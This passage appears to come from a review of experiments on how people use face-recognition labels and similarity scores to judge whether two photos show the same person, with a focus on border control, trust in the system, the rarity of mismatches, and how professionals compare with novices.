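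People relied on the label most when they were unsure. When the label was right, they switched to the system's answer on 30% of the pairs where they had guessed, 16% where they had called their answer probable and 7% where they had called it definite. When the label was wrong, the figures were 33%, 15% and 7%. These percentages include pairs on which the person and the system already agreed. The published counts suggest that, where they disagreed, people switched about half the time when the system was right and about 40% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad.

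Relying on the system still helped overall, because it was right on 12 pairs for every one it got wrong. Across the whole experiment, switching to the system's label corrected 1,513 answers and made 138 correct ones wrong. These totals are a poor guide to how well people would catch impostors, which depends on the few pairs that the system gets wrong. On those pairs, the share of correct answers fell by 44% after a two-second look, 45% after five seconds and 31% after ten. The differences between these figures weren't statistically significant, but each person saw only two wrong labels at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

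The difficulty of the faces also affects how well people judge the advice. For *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) recruited 320 people, who each judged 30 pairs of faces from either a normal or a hard set. Both sets had 24 match pairs and six mismatch pairs. The hard set contained pairs that earlier participants had been least sure about. One group worked without help. The others answered first, then saw a system's advice and could change their answers. Depending on the group, the system was right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time, or became more or less accurate during the task.

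People working on hard pairs were less accurate, more easily misled by bad advice and less able to tell how accurate the system was. So officers may be worst at judging the system on the pairs where they most want its help.

This experiment doesn't show the effect of a label alone, because the advice always came with a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score also gave no sign of when the advice was wrong. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues created wrong answers by subtracting the real score from 1, so a matching pair that scored 0.90 appeared as 0.10. Both scores are equally far from the 0.50 threshold, so the wrong answer looked as certain as the right one would have.

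### Why a score should help

Participants in Hua and colleagues' study were right on 57% of their guesses and 74% of their definite answers, so their own certainty was a rough guide to whether they were right. They had no such guide to the reliability of the system's answers.

A similarity score could provide one. If the person and the system make their errors independently, the best way to combine their evidence is to apply Bayes' rule to both:

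odds of a match = odds before × likelihood ratio from the person × likelihood ratio from the system

The likelihood ratios here are for a match, not for an impostor as in the border example. The rule weights each party by its reliability, because weak evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds.

Suppose that half of all pairs are matches and that a reviewer is right 80% of the time on both matching and non-matching pairs. If she thinks two faces are different, her judgement has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or ¼, for a match. The system labels the pair a match and makes one error in 42 on each kind of pair, so its label has a likelihood ratio of 41. The odds of a match are therefore 41 × ¼, or about 10 to 1, and she should accept the label despite her doubts.

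Now suppose she also sees the score and knows how strong it is as evidence. The likelihood ratios for the two scores below are invented.

| What she sees | Likelihood ratio from the system | Odds after adding her own view | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Match" only | 41 | About 10 to 1 for a match | Match |
| "Match", score far above the threshold | 400 | 100 to 1 for a match | Match |
| "Match", score just above the threshold | 2 | 2 to 1 for a mismatch | Mismatch |

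If she sees only the label, she should give the same answer in every row, even though her own judgement ought to decide the last row. The better the system is overall, the less reason she has to overrule a label, even on the few pairs where she could correct the system.

Signal detection theory also gives an upper limit for the pair working together. If both have graded evidence, their errors are independent, and the evidence follows bell curves of equal width,

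d′ of the team = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the system²)

A person with a d′ of 1.63 and a system with a d′ of 3.96 could together reach 4.28, slightly better than the system alone. The real limit is probably lower, because people and algorithms tend to find some of the same pairs difficult. Carragher and Hancock found that people's accuracy rose with a real algorithm's scores on match pairs (a correlation of 0.56) and fell slightly with them on mismatch pairs (−0.27).

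A researcher can keep the two judgements independent by collecting them separately and averaging them with a formula, but a reviewer who sees the system's answer on her screen has to weigh the two in her head.

### A label against a label with a score

Carragher and Hancock tested whether people could use a score in this way. In Experiment 1a, people judged 84 pairs alone, half of them matches, and then another 84 with a line on the screen such as "Computer says: same". In Experiment 1b, different people did the same task, but the line also gave a similarity score, such as "Computer says: 0.75 (same)". A control group in each experiment judged both sets of pairs without help.

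The simulated system was right on 97.6% of pairs in both experiments. The researchers told participants this and asked them to correct the system when they thought it was wrong. The real algorithm behind it had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers created errors by reversing its decision on the match pair and the mismatch pair closest to its threshold in each set of 84 pairs.

For Experiment 1b, the researchers also replaced the algorithm's raw scores with new ones between 0 and 1. The new scores kept the pairs in the same order and were spread evenly around a threshold of 0.50, which the researchers explained to participants. The average score was 0.23 for correct decisions on mismatch pairs and 0.77 for correct decisions on match pairs. The two wrong decisions had scores of 0.45 and 0.55.

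Before running Experiment 1b, Carragher and Hancock publicly recorded their prediction that the score would make the system less helpful. People in Experiment 1a had already overruled the system too often. The researchers thought a score close to 0.50 would encourage people to overrule it even more, and that most of those changes would be mistakes because the system was so accurate.

| What people saw | People | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with help | d′ alone | d′ with help |
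|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label (1a) | 53 | 75.5% | 83.5% | 1.67 | 2.34 |
| Label and score (1b) | 48 | 76.2% | 86.6% | 1.63 | 2.52 |

Both kinds of help improved people's ability to tell match pairs from mismatch pairs. This ability hardly changed in the control groups, so practice doesn't explain the gains. In both experiments, participants, including those in the control groups, became less inclined to answer "different" in the second half.

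The gain was 8.0 percentage points with the label alone and 10.4 with the label and score, so the predicted harm didn't appear. The difference between the gains wasn't statistically significant. If the score had no effect, the planned comparison, which used d′ and included the control groups, would show a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time (F(1,190) = 1.29, p = .258). Carragher and Hancock concluded that aided performance didn't depend on whether people saw the score.

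### How much the comparison could detect

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Given the published uncertainty ranges for the two gains, the score could have changed accuracy by anywhere from about −0.8 to +5.6 points. An increase of 5.6 points would add substantially to the 8.0-point gain from the label alone. The experiment makes serious harm to overall accuracy unlikely, at least under these conditions, but it doesn't show that the score was useless.

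The range is wide partly because of the sample size. The researchers planned for enough people to detect a medium-to-large difference between having help and having none. The difference between two kinds of help is probably smaller, so detecting it would require many more people.

The two kinds of help were also tested on separate samples. Each experiment randomly assigned participants to receive help or to be in a control group, but participants were not randomly assigned to Experiment 1a or 1b. The groups performed similarly when working alone, but they may have differed in other ways, such as how willing they were to take advice from a computer. Showing labels and scores to the same people, or randomly assigning people to one display, would have been a better test.

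Participants could answer only "same" or "different", so the experiment would also have missed changes in their confidence. A reviewer who moves from "certainly the same person" to "probably, but I'd like to see another document" has used the score well, but her answer is still "same". Howard and colleagues' seven-point scale could detect such changes. Their labels moved ratings by an average of 0.39 points, which often isn't enough to change an answer from "same" to "different" or the reverse.

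The most serious limitation is that each participant saw only two system errors. Even if nobody had corrected either error without the score and everyone had corrected both with it, accuracy would have risen by only two pairs in 84, or 2.4 percentage points. Overall accuracy in this experiment therefore mostly measures whether people accept correct decisions, rather than whether a score helps them catch an impostor.

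In Experiment 1a, where people saw only the label, accuracy fell by about 5 points on match pairs and 15 points on mismatch pairs when the label was wrong. The paper does not report accuracy separately for wrongly labelled pairs in Experiment 1b, so the effect of the 0.45 and 0.55 scores on those decisions is unknown.

Those two scores were the closest to the threshold, and the only ones between 0.42 and 0.58. Someone who accepted every decision except those two would have judged all 84 pairs correctly without looking at the faces. Participants, who didn't know this, averaged 86.6%. Real errors are rarely so easy to separate from correct decisions.

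Participants made most of their mistakes by overruling the system when it was right. An accuracy of 86.6% means about 11 errors in 84 pairs. The system made only two, so at least nine of the 11 must have come from rejecting a correct label. In Experiment 1a, the equivalent figure was about 12 out of 14. People who accepted every label would have done much better in either experiment.

Participants in Experiment 1b saw the score with its scale, its threshold and the system's stated accuracy, so the result can't show how people respond to a score alone when they don't know the threshold.

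### Stated accuracy, obvious errors and trust

Carragher and Hancock ran two further experiments, using labels without scores, to test whether people would make better use of a good system if told how good it was. They told one set of participants that the system was right on 92.9% of pairs, and another only that it was right on "most". Accuracy rose by 7.4 points in the first set and 7.0 in the second, and the difference wasn't significant.

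Other participants had help from a system that was right on only 54.8% of pairs. Their accuracy barely changed, whether or not they knew that figure. They seem to have worked out from the faces that its advice was poor, which is easier when a system is wrong on nearly half of all pairs than when it is wrong on one in a thousand.

Reviewers can't be relied on to catch a system's mistake, even one that would have been obvious to them without the label. In a final experiment, Carragher and Hancock tested whether people trust a system less when its mistakes are obvious. They compared two systems that were each right on 90.5% of pairs. One made its errors on pairs that nearly everyone judges correctly, and the other on pairs that people find hardest. People reached about 83% accuracy with either system. Even on the easy pairs, where at least 89% of people working alone had been right, accuracy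 fell when the label was wrong.

Carragher and colleagues' earlier evidence on trust came from questions asked after the task, so in a new experiment they asked 160 people about their trust before showing them any of the system's decisions on the test pairs. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with labels from a system that was right 95% of the time. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the labels.

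The 130 people who said they trusted the system had a median gain of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 points for the 30 who said they didn't. The researchers also subtracted each person's confidence in their own ability from their trust in the system. People with a larger difference achieved more of their possible improvement, with a moderate correlation of 0.32. The researchers measured trust but didn't try to change it, so something else about these people could explain the link.

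The weighting rule requires people to know how reliable they are, but participants' confidence in their ability to match faces had almost no relation to how well they had just done alone. Although they knew the system was right 95% of the time, they predicted on average that they would be right on only 81.5% of pairs with its help. Only 12 of the 160 thought they would do better than the system alone.

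Even participants who trusted the system were less accurate, on average, than the system alone. A few participants, however, judged all 40 pairs correctly by accepting the 38 correct labels and overruling the two wrong ones.

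## A score instead of a label when impostors are rare

Half of the pairs in Carragher and Hancock's test were mismatches, far more than at any border, and people could answer only "same" or "different". Mueller and colleagues made mismatches rare, used the unaltered output of a real system, and asked people how sure they were. They also showed one group a similarity score instead of a label. The results are the strongest evidence so far for showing a score, and the researchers recommend always giving users one.

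### Sixteen mismatches in 160 pairs

The test contained 160 pairs of male faces, of which 16 were mismatches. To reflect London's population in the 2021 census, the researchers made 54% of the pairs White, 21% Asian, 14% Black and 11% mixed or other. Many of the pairs were hard. In a pilot with 30 people, average accuracy was 64%, ranging from 23% on the hardest pair to 97% on the easiest.

All the participants lived in London and took part online. The researchers told them that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Participants then judged each pair twice in a row:

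1. The pair appeared with the words "No computer response", and the participant rated it on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same".
2. The same pair appeared again with the system's output, and the participant rated it again.

One group of 54 people saw only the system's similarity score, after the researchers had explained its range and its threshold of 0.50. Another group of 56 saw only the label "match" or "mismatch". The system was right about all 160 pairs, and the researchers added no errors.

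### Equal sensitivity, different leanings

The researchers counted the lower three ratings as "different" and the upper three as "same" to calculate sensitivity (d′) and criterion. Scores and labels both made people much better at telling match pairs from mismatch pairs, by about the same amount. The published test statistics imply that the two gains in d′ differed by about 15% of the average gain. The uncertainty range extends to about 46%, so one display could still have a moderate advantage that this experiment was too small to confirm. Nobody reached 100% accuracy, although anyone who accepted every decision would have.

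The groups did differ in their criterion. Both leaned towards "match", but the label group leaned further (p = .003) and made more errors on mismatch pairs as a result. Its bias grew quickly early in the test and then levelled off, while the score group's grew slowly.

Mueller and colleagues' explanation is that participants who read "match" nine times out of ten come to expect it. Those who see scores, such as 0.55 for one pair and 0.90 for the next, also learn that most pairs match, but they can tell that the evidence for some of them is weak.

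### Confidence that follows the score

The researchers also measured how far each person's rating moved after seeing the output. Because someone who has already chosen 5 can move up by only one point, they divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction:

if the rating rose: change = (after − before) / (6 − before)

if the rating fell: change = (after − before) / (before − 1)

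A move from 4 to 5 covers half the distance to the top of the scale, so it counts as 0.5. A move from 5 to 6 counts as 1, and a move from 5 down to 3 counts as −0.5. The researchers then checked whether the change for each pair of faces was related to the system's score for that pair.

| What people saw | Correlation for the 144 match pairs | Correlation for the 16 mismatch pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.68 | 0.63 |
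| Label | −0.11 | 0.06 |

People in the score group became much more certain of a match when the score was high and of a mismatch when it was low. Their ratings changed far less when the score was close to the threshold. In the label group, ratings changed by about the same amount whatever the score, because these people couldn't see it.

People and the system partly agree about which faces look alike, so some correlation might have appeared even if nobody had used the score. That explanation is unlikely, because the label group judged the same faces and showed no such pattern. The evidence is much weaker for mismatch pairs, which an officer most needs to judge well, than for match pairs. With only 16 mismatch pairs, the plausible range for the correlation is about 0.19 to 0.86 in the score group and about −0.45 to 0.54 in the label group, so the two ranges overlap.

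Confidence can improve in this way without accuracy improving, because accuracy depends only on which half of the scale a rating falls in. Suppose two reviewers both rate a match pair 4, meaning they guess that the faces are the same. One then sees a score of 0.55 and stays at 4, while the other sees "match" and moves to 6. Both are correct, but only the first still has a reason to ask for another document. Her caution counts as calibrated trust if the system is more likely to be wrong near its threshold.

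On these 160 pairs, though, the system was never wrong, so the results justified the label group's high confidence near the threshold. Mueller and colleagues call this group "relatively overconfident" because the study measured how closely people's confidence followed the strength of the system's evidence, which was weak near the threshold. Confidence that follows the evidence would be better calibrated at a checkpoint if the system's errors cluster near the threshold, as they did with the software that Kokje and colleagues used.

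### The case for scores at borders

Mueller and colleagues argue that accepting an impostor is a particularly serious mistake in national security. Their example is Shamima Begum, who left Britain in 2015 using her older sister's passport. Labels seem to encourage this mistake by making people more willing to say "match", and they also seem to make people too sure about borderline pairs. People shown a score leaned less toward "match" and gave more cautious ratings near the threshold, with no loss of sensitivity. The researchers therefore recommend always showing the score and teaching users the kinds of error the system makes.

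The researchers acknowledge that their participants faced no rewards for correct answers or penalties for wrong ones. Officers who know the consequences of admitting an impostor may already be less inclined to answer "match". The researchers call for a study of police and border staff.

A reviewer who leans less towards accepting a match stops more impostors but also more genuine travellers. The table shows a hypothetical reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 who judges 1,000 travellers, 100 of them impostors.

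| Criterion | Genuine travellers stopped | Impostors admitted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no leaning) | 204 | 23 | 77% |
| −0.5 | 95 | 40 | 86% |
| −1.46 | 12 | 76 | 91% |

In the last row, this reviewer makes as many correct decisions as possible but admits three-quarters of the impostors. Strongly favouring "match" is therefore sensible when mismatches are rare and the goal is to be right as often as possible, but it is a bad policy for border control.

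If officers move from a criterion of −0.5 to 0, they catch about 17 more impostors and stop 109 more genuine travellers, or about six for each extra impostor. If only one traveller in a thousand is an impostor, the same change stops about 690 genuine travellers for each extra impostor caught. That may be acceptable if a stop means one more question at the desk, but hardly if it means an hour in a side room. An agency can't judge whether the change is worthwhile until it has decided what happens to the travellers its officers stop.

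### Did the labels cause the leaning?

The recommendation also depends on the display having caused the difference in leaning. Like Carragher and Hancock, the researchers tested the two displays in separate studies instead of randomly assigning people to one. However, they recruited both groups through the same website under the same rules.

This matters because people differ in how readily they say "match" (their criterion), and the differences last. In *Decision-Making Framing in Facial Image Comparison* (Baker and Bindemann, 2025), 189 people took the same face-matching test twice, and their criteria on the two attempts correlated at 0.72. *A criterion-placement theory of face matching* (Baker, Mondloch and colleagues, 2026) also describes systematic differences in where people place their criterion. The significance test allows for chance differences in who joined each group, but not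 for anything that systematically brought different people to the two studies.

Another complication is that the label group already leaned further towards "match" in its first ratings, which people gave before they saw the output for that pair. Seeing the output then shifted the criterion in both groups. The two shifts did not differ significantly (p = .25), but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

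A display could still affect these first ratings, because by the twentieth pair a participant had already seen 19 outputs. The leaning grew rapidly in the label group, which fits this account. But the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers could have separated these possibilities by having everyone judge a set of pairs before seeing any output.

A further experiment by Mueller and colleagues makes it less likely that the labels caused the lean towards "match". They asked 111 other people to judge the same 160 pairs without help or any mention of a system. These people leaned towards "match" about as much as the label group, with no significant difference, and more than the score group.

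If labels had caused the leaning towards "match", people who never saw one should have leaned less than the label group. More likely, the rarity of mismatches pushed everyone towards "match", and the score partly offset this. Mueller and colleagues describe the effect this way when they report the comparison, but their conclusion emphasises the shift among people who saw labels. Removing labels should help a border agency if they cause the leaning, but if rarity causes it, removing them and putting nothing in their place would leave officers leaning just as far.

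The comparison with the third group is fairly weak. The difference between that group and the score group was small to moderate, at 0.36 standard deviations. The published p value of .01 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about .02. Unlike the score group, the third group first rated how similar the faces were in all 160 pairs, so its members had already seen every pair once before deciding which ones matched.

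### What rare mismatches do to human judgement

Other research helps show whether rarity alone could have produced the leaning. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, compared tests in which 50% or 10% of the pairs were mismatches. According to Medical Xpress (2014), their volunteers matched recent photographs to student ID photos up to seven years old. Mueller and colleagues report that the volunteers missed about a quarter of mismatches when these were common and nearly half when they were rare, while Medical Xpress gives the first figure as about 20%.

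The effect was hard to remove. Papesh and Goldinger let people correct their answers, had them state how certain they were, and gave them a second look at the faces, but people still missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare. A border agency therefore can't expect much from just telling officers to look again.

In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake IDs, participants made more errors on matches or mismatches, whichever made up only 20% of the test. The study estimates that fewer than 1% of passengers carry a fake ID, and suggests that laboratory tests therefore understate how many fakes a real screener would miss. *When experience does not promote expertise* found security professionals no better than other people at matching faces to IDs, and attributes their errors partly to limited awareness of how often they make mistakes, especially when fakes are rare.

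Not every experiment finds that people are more likely to miss mismatches when they are rare. Kokje and colleagues cite earlier work in which people detected mismatches equally well whether they made up 2% or 50% of the pairs. A thesis that pooled earlier studies, *An analysis of face matching accuracy and related variables*, found no significant overall effect of the mismatch rate.

Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. Baker and Bindemann randomly assigned 208 people to a test in which either 50% or 80% of the pairs were matches, and told them the rate. They then compared the groups on 40 pairs that everyone judged, half of them matches. People in the 80% group were much more inclined to answer "same", but their sensitivity and percentage of correct answers were similar to the other group's. They gained on match pairs roughly what they lost on mismatch pairs.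 Researchers who reported only overall accuracy on a balanced set like this would find no effect, even though more impostors would get through.

The unchanged sensitivity also suggests that people examined the faces just as carefully when mismatches were rare, but wanted stronger evidence before answering "different".

Kokje and colleagues tested how the rarity of mismatches affects people's judgments when a system's labels are on the screen. Seventy-eight people judged three blocks of 40 face pairs, in which 50%, 10% and 5% were mismatches. The researchers didn't tell them these rates. People showed little or no bias in the balanced block, but a considerable bias towards answering "match" in the other two. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the blocks, and neither did the gap in accuracy between match and mismatch pairs.

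The second of those null results is weak because the two blocks with rare mismatches contained only four and two mismatches. Each block also used different faces. People did worse on mismatches in the 10% block, though the difference just missed significance (p = .053), and the estimated difference in the 5% block was slightly in the opposite direction. A couple of unusually easy or difficult faces could produce either result. The change in leaning is more informative because the same people shifted in both blocks, and in the direction that other studies had found.

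Feedback may explain more of the disagreement. Kokje and colleagues note that Papesh and Goldinger told people whether their answers were right, while the studies that found no effect on accuracy did not. When mismatches are rare, this feedback is lopsided. If 10 of 100 pairs are mismatches, someone who errs on 20% of both kinds of pair wrongly answers "different" 18 times and "same" twice, so nine out of ten corrections encourage her to say "same" more often.

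Participants in Mueller and colleagues' main experiment also received something close to feedback, because a system they knew to be extremely accurate gave its answer after every first rating. A label is a blunt correction, while a score of 0.55 leaves some doubt, which could be why the leaning towards "match" grew faster in the label group. Feedback can't be the whole cause, since people leaned towards "match" without it in experiments by Baker and Bindemann and by Kokje and colleagues.

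Evidence is also mixed on whether telling people the mismatch rate helps. In a follow-up experiment, *An analysis of face matching accuracy and related variables* found that awareness of the rate reduced the effect of rarity. But Baker and Bindemann told everyone the rate and still found a large shift in criterion, and the people who saw scores or labels in the London experiment leaned towards "match" although they knew that about 10% of pairs were mismatches. Telling officers how rare impostors are may even strengthen this leaning, since it gives them a good reason to expect a match.

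Across these studies, the evidence that people shift towards answering "match" when impostors are rare is stronger than the evidence for how many more mismatches they miss. The shift appears with and without a system's help, so rarity alone could explain it in both the label group and the unaided group. It is less certain that a score reduces the shift, because the only evidence is one comparison between groups that the researchers did not form at random.

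### Trust, and a system that made no mistakes

Only the label group answered questions about trust, so the experiment can't show whether a score makes people trust a system more or less. In that group, trust in AI, measured with ten questions, had almost no correlation with accuracy with the system's help (−0.08) or with the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved (−0.04). Carragher and colleagues had found that people who trusted their system gained more from it. The results may differ because the ten questions were about AI in general, and a person can be wary of AI but still accept advice from one system with a stated accuracy of 99.9%.

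Skill was a better predictor than trust of how well people used the system's advice. People who were more accurate on their own achieved a larger share of the improvement open to them (a correlation of 0.37). This is a problem for any display meant to support weak face matchers, who have the most to gain from the advice. The researchers didn't report the same analysis for the score group, so we don't know whether a score would have helped weaker matchers use the advice better.

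The system made no errors, so neither group had a wrong decision to catch, and participants were wrong every time they overruled it. The link between scores and confidence suggests that the effect of a score would depend on the kind of error. If an impostor scored 0.54, just above the threshold, reviewers who saw the number would probably stay doubtful and might question him. If the impostor were the passport holder's brother and scored 0.85, following the score would make reviewers more certain that he was the passport holder.

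## Dissimilarity scores and trust in a system that errs

Mueller and colleagues' system was never wrong, so doubting it could only do harm. To learn whether a score helps people doubt the right decisions, a researcher has to include some wrong ones and ask people how much they trust each decision. Ng (2024) did this in a series of doctoral experiments at the University of Glasgow, reported in *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*. The experiments used a dissimilarity score, so a high number counts against a match. Ng took the idea partly from an aviation study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which a decision aid's changing confidence helped people judge when to rely on it.

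### A weak score on its own

In Pilot Study 2, 32 students judged the 40 pairs of the Kent Face Matching Test, each a studio portrait and a student ID photo. Some had no help, while the others saw an unlabeled dissimilarity score below each pair, after a brief explanation of how to use it.

The score came from a weak algorithm, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.74. The AUC is the chance that the algorithm rates two randomly chosen photos of the same person as more alike than two randomly chosen photos of different people, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This algorithm would get that comparison wrong about a quarter of the time.

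Students without the score judged 67.5% of match pairs and 68.4% of mismatch pairs correctly. Those with the score judged 64.7% and 59.7% correctly, but the overall difference in accuracy wasn't significant (p = .134). Ng reports that sensitivity was significantly lower with the score (p = .024). Calculated from the group averages, d′ is about 0.93 without the score and 0.62 with it.

The sensitivity result is weak because the published test, F(1,62) = 5.38, doesn't fit the sample. The second number in the brackets, the degrees of freedom, depends on the number of separate measurements. It should be 30 for 32 people split into two groups, with one d′ each. A value of 62 fits 64 measurements, so the analysis may have counted everyone twice, perhaps once for match pairs and once for mismatch pairs. If so, the corrected test would be roughly F(1,30) = 2.6, p ≈ .12, and the difference would no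 longer be significant.

There is still no sign that the score helped, although it contained useful information. If its values follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.74 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.91, so the software was about as good as an unaided student. If the student and the software made independent errors, the two together could have reached a d′ of about 1.3, or 74% correct. Ng suggests that the students may not have understood how to use the score, but nobody checked. The score measured dissimilarity, so a student who thought a high number meant a good match would have used it backwards.

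### A perfect system and a poor one

Ng's Experiment 1 used labels without scores to test whether people trust a better system more. The analysis covered 100 people, who judged the same 40 pairs. One group saw only correct labels, another saw labels that were wrong for 12 pairs, and a third saw no labels. Ng warned the two groups who saw labels that the advice might be inaccurate, and asked them to rate their trust in it for every pair.

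People didn't trust the perfect system more than the one that was wrong on 30% of pairs. Their average trust ratings were 58 on match pairs and 52 on mismatch pairs for the perfect system, and 64 and 57 for the other, but the difference between the systems wasn't significant. Nobody told participants whether an answer was right, and 40 pairs of difficult faces evidently weren't enough for them to work out how good the system was.

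The perfect labels didn't improve sensitivity either. Sensitivity was 0.84 with perfect labels, 0.83 with flawed ones and 0.86 with none. Carragher and Hancock had found clear gains from an accurate system, even among participants who knew only that it was right on "most" pairs. Ng's warning that the advice might be inaccurate may have made people more reluctant to follow it. Compared with no labels, the flawed labels did make people more inclined to answer "match".

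### Trust in right and wrong labels

In Experiment 2, Ng measured trust in individual labels. Thirty-six people recruited online judged two blocks of 54 pairs. Every pair had a label, and in one block it also had a dissimilarity score, this time from the more accurate software used in Experiment 1. In each block, Ng labelled 25 of about 50 match pairs "different". Participants knew the advice could be wrong and rated their trust in each label from 0 to 100.

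The table covers match pairs only, because Ng excluded the few mismatch pairs from the analysis.

| Label | Accuracy with score | Accuracy without score | Trust with score | Trust without score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ("same") | 84.8% | 85.1% | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| Wrong ("different") | 55.2% | 57.0% | 45.8 | 45.6 |

Showing the score did not appear to help people calibrate their trust. People didn't overrule more of the wrong labels when they saw it, so their accuracy on those pairs didn't rise. Better calibration would also have widened the gap between trust in right labels and trust in wrong ones, but the gap was 21.6 points with the score and 24.5 without it, and the difference wasn't significant. Ng's published margin of error runs from a gap 10 points narrower with the score to one 4 points wider, so a large improvement in calibration is unlikely, at least with these faces and labels.

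Participants trusted wrong labels less in both blocks, probably because they could see the faces. Someone who thinks two photos show the same woman will distrust a "different" label, with or without a number beside it. The trust rating may therefore have measured little more than whether the person agreed with the label.

Ng suggests instead that participants distrusted some labels but followed them anyway, which the averages can't establish. A person who believed 44% of the wrong labels and rejected the rest would also have an accuracy of 56% and a middling average trust rating. Ng's statistical model fits this simpler account. Its estimates imply that higher trust went with correct answers when the label was right and incorrect answers when it was wrong, as would happen if people followed the labels they trusted. A questionnaire about participants' general willingness to trust such systems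 did not predict their answers.

### Why the score could not expose the errors

A score can help someone catch a wrong label only if it gives them a reason to doubt the label. Ng's design made that difficult because it assigned the wrong labels to the match pairs with the highest dissimilarity scores.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the match pairs in a block have dissimilarity scores from 0.30 to 0.55, and that the software declares a mismatch above 0.60. If the half with the highest scores is given the wrong label, a pair at 0.32 appears as "same" and a pair at 0.52 as "different". The higher number goes with "different", as it should, so nothing looks wrong. Only someone who knew the threshold was 0.60 could see that 0.52 should have produced "same". Ng explained that the system compares the score with a threshold, but the thesis doesn't record whether participants learned its value,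 and no test checked what they had understood.

The choice of pairs also makes the effect of a wrong label hard to measure. Carragher and Hancock found that people tend to struggle with the match pairs that an algorithm scores as least alike. Some of the drop from 85% to about 56% may therefore have come from harder pairs. Ng had no unlabelled pairs for comparison. Fysh and Bindemann avoided this problem by rotating their labels.

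Because the analysis also left out mismatch pairs, every correct label in it was "same" and every wrong label was "different". People may therefore have trusted the wrong labels less because they said "different", not because they were wrong. Trust in the perfect system in Experiment 1 was about six points lower on mismatch pairs, which weakly suggests this, but the difference wasn't significant.

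The results therefore concern one kind of error, the rejection of a genuine traveller, by a system that makes it far too often. Under Frontex's limit, a gate should reject fewer than 5% of match pairs, but this system rejected about half. People may respond differently to a system that is almost always right, because they have more reason to accept its rare mistakes.

For an agency worried about impostors, the omitted error, a false match between two different people, is the important one. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, studied how well people catch this error without a label or score. They collected pairs of different people that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. After removing twins, they sorted each of four algorithms' pairs into three ranges by how strict a threshold the pairs could pass, and took the three highest-scoring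 pairs from each range. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then rated pairs from one of the algorithms, along with a few pairs that did show the same person.

The volunteers caught some false matches but did worse on those that passed the stricter thresholds, which had the highest similarity scores. Showing the score would therefore give the most support to the false matches that people find hardest to spot, much as the high dissimilarity scores supported the wrong labels in Ng's study. The volunteers' performance also differed between algorithms of similar accuracy, so an agency can't assume that its officers will catch one product's errors as well as another's.

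### Professionals and novices

Ng's Experiment 3 tested whether professional experience protects people from being misled by wrong labels. It compared 28 professionals, recruited through an association for people in face-matching work, with 28 novices of similar age and the same mix of men and women. Seventeen of the professionals were facial examiners, who make slow, detailed comparisons for forensic purposes. Three were facial reviewers, who make quick decisions in large numbers, two were police investigators, and the thesis lists the remaining six only as "other".

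Everyone judged 40 pairs from a newer version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test. They gave a first answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw a label, rated their trust in it, and answered again. Half the labels were wrong. Ng showed no scores and told participants that the system's reliability was unknown.

| Group | Accuracy, right label | Accuracy, wrong label | Trust, right label | Trust, wrong label |
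|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 95.4% | 71.8% | 55.4 | 35.1 |
| Novices | 87.5% | 68.2% | 71.7 | 52.3 |

The professionals were clearly more accurate when the label was right, but when it was wrong their lead shrank to 3.6 points and was not statistically significant. The groups were so small that the professionals could still have had a real advantage of roughly 10 points on wrongly labelled pairs, but the experiment gives no good evidence of one.

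The professionals trusted the labels less than the novices did, by about 16 points when the labels were right and 17 when they were wrong. (The thesis's closing chapter describes the two groups' trust as no different, which contradicts these results.) Both groups trusted right labels about 20 points more than wrong ones, so the professionals were more sceptical overall but no better at telling which labels to doubt.

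The professionals scored slightly higher than the novices on a questionnaire about trusting AI, so their scepticism wasn't a general dislike of technology. Questionnaire scores predicted how much novices trusted the labels, but not how much professionals did. Ng suggests that professionals' trust may depend more on the system's performance than on their attitude to AI.

Ng concludes that the labels did not affect either group's leaning towards "match" or "mismatch", because the average criterion was close to zero for both right and wrong labels. But that average hides the effect. Wrong labels push people towards "different" on match pairs and towards "same" on mismatch pairs, so the two shifts cancel out. Grouping the answers by label, as with Fysh and Bindemann's results, brings them back:

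| Group | Label | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | "Same" | 2.19 | −0.49 |
| Professionals | "Different" | 1.95 | +0.37 |
| Novices | "Same" | 1.63 | −0.31 |
| Novices | "Different" | 1.59 | +0.31 |

These values are approximate because they come from group averages. Professionals were better than novices at telling match pairs from mismatch pairs whichever label they saw, but the label also shifted their criterion more, by about 0.9 compared with 0.6 for the novices.

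The changes between first and second answers are consistent with this. Professionals changed their answers less often than novices overall, and people in both groups were more likely to change an answer they had been unsure of. But professionals changed a right answer to a wrong one almost as often as novices did, in 14.8% of responses on match pairs and 8.8% on mismatch pairs, compared with 15.5% and 9.4% for novices.

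These professionals may also be a poor guide to border staff. Most were forensic examiners, and as a group they outperformed novices. The passport officers tested by White and colleagues were no better than the general population on the earlier Glasgow test. Carragher and colleagues suggest that people who use face recognition at work may come to trust it more, because their participants' trust rose after a single session with an accurate system. Ng's professionals trusted the labels less than the novices did. The novices' answers after the test suggested that they had little exposure to the technology because their jobs didn't require it, but the thesis doesn't report how many of the professionals used it at work.

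### Professionals and scores

No published experiment appears to have shown similarity scores to face-matching professionals and measured the effect on their decisions. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) includes judgements from 27 forensic examiners and a machine's similarity scores for the same pairs of faces. However, the researchers combined the judgements and scores afterwards with a formula, so the examiners never had to interpret a score.

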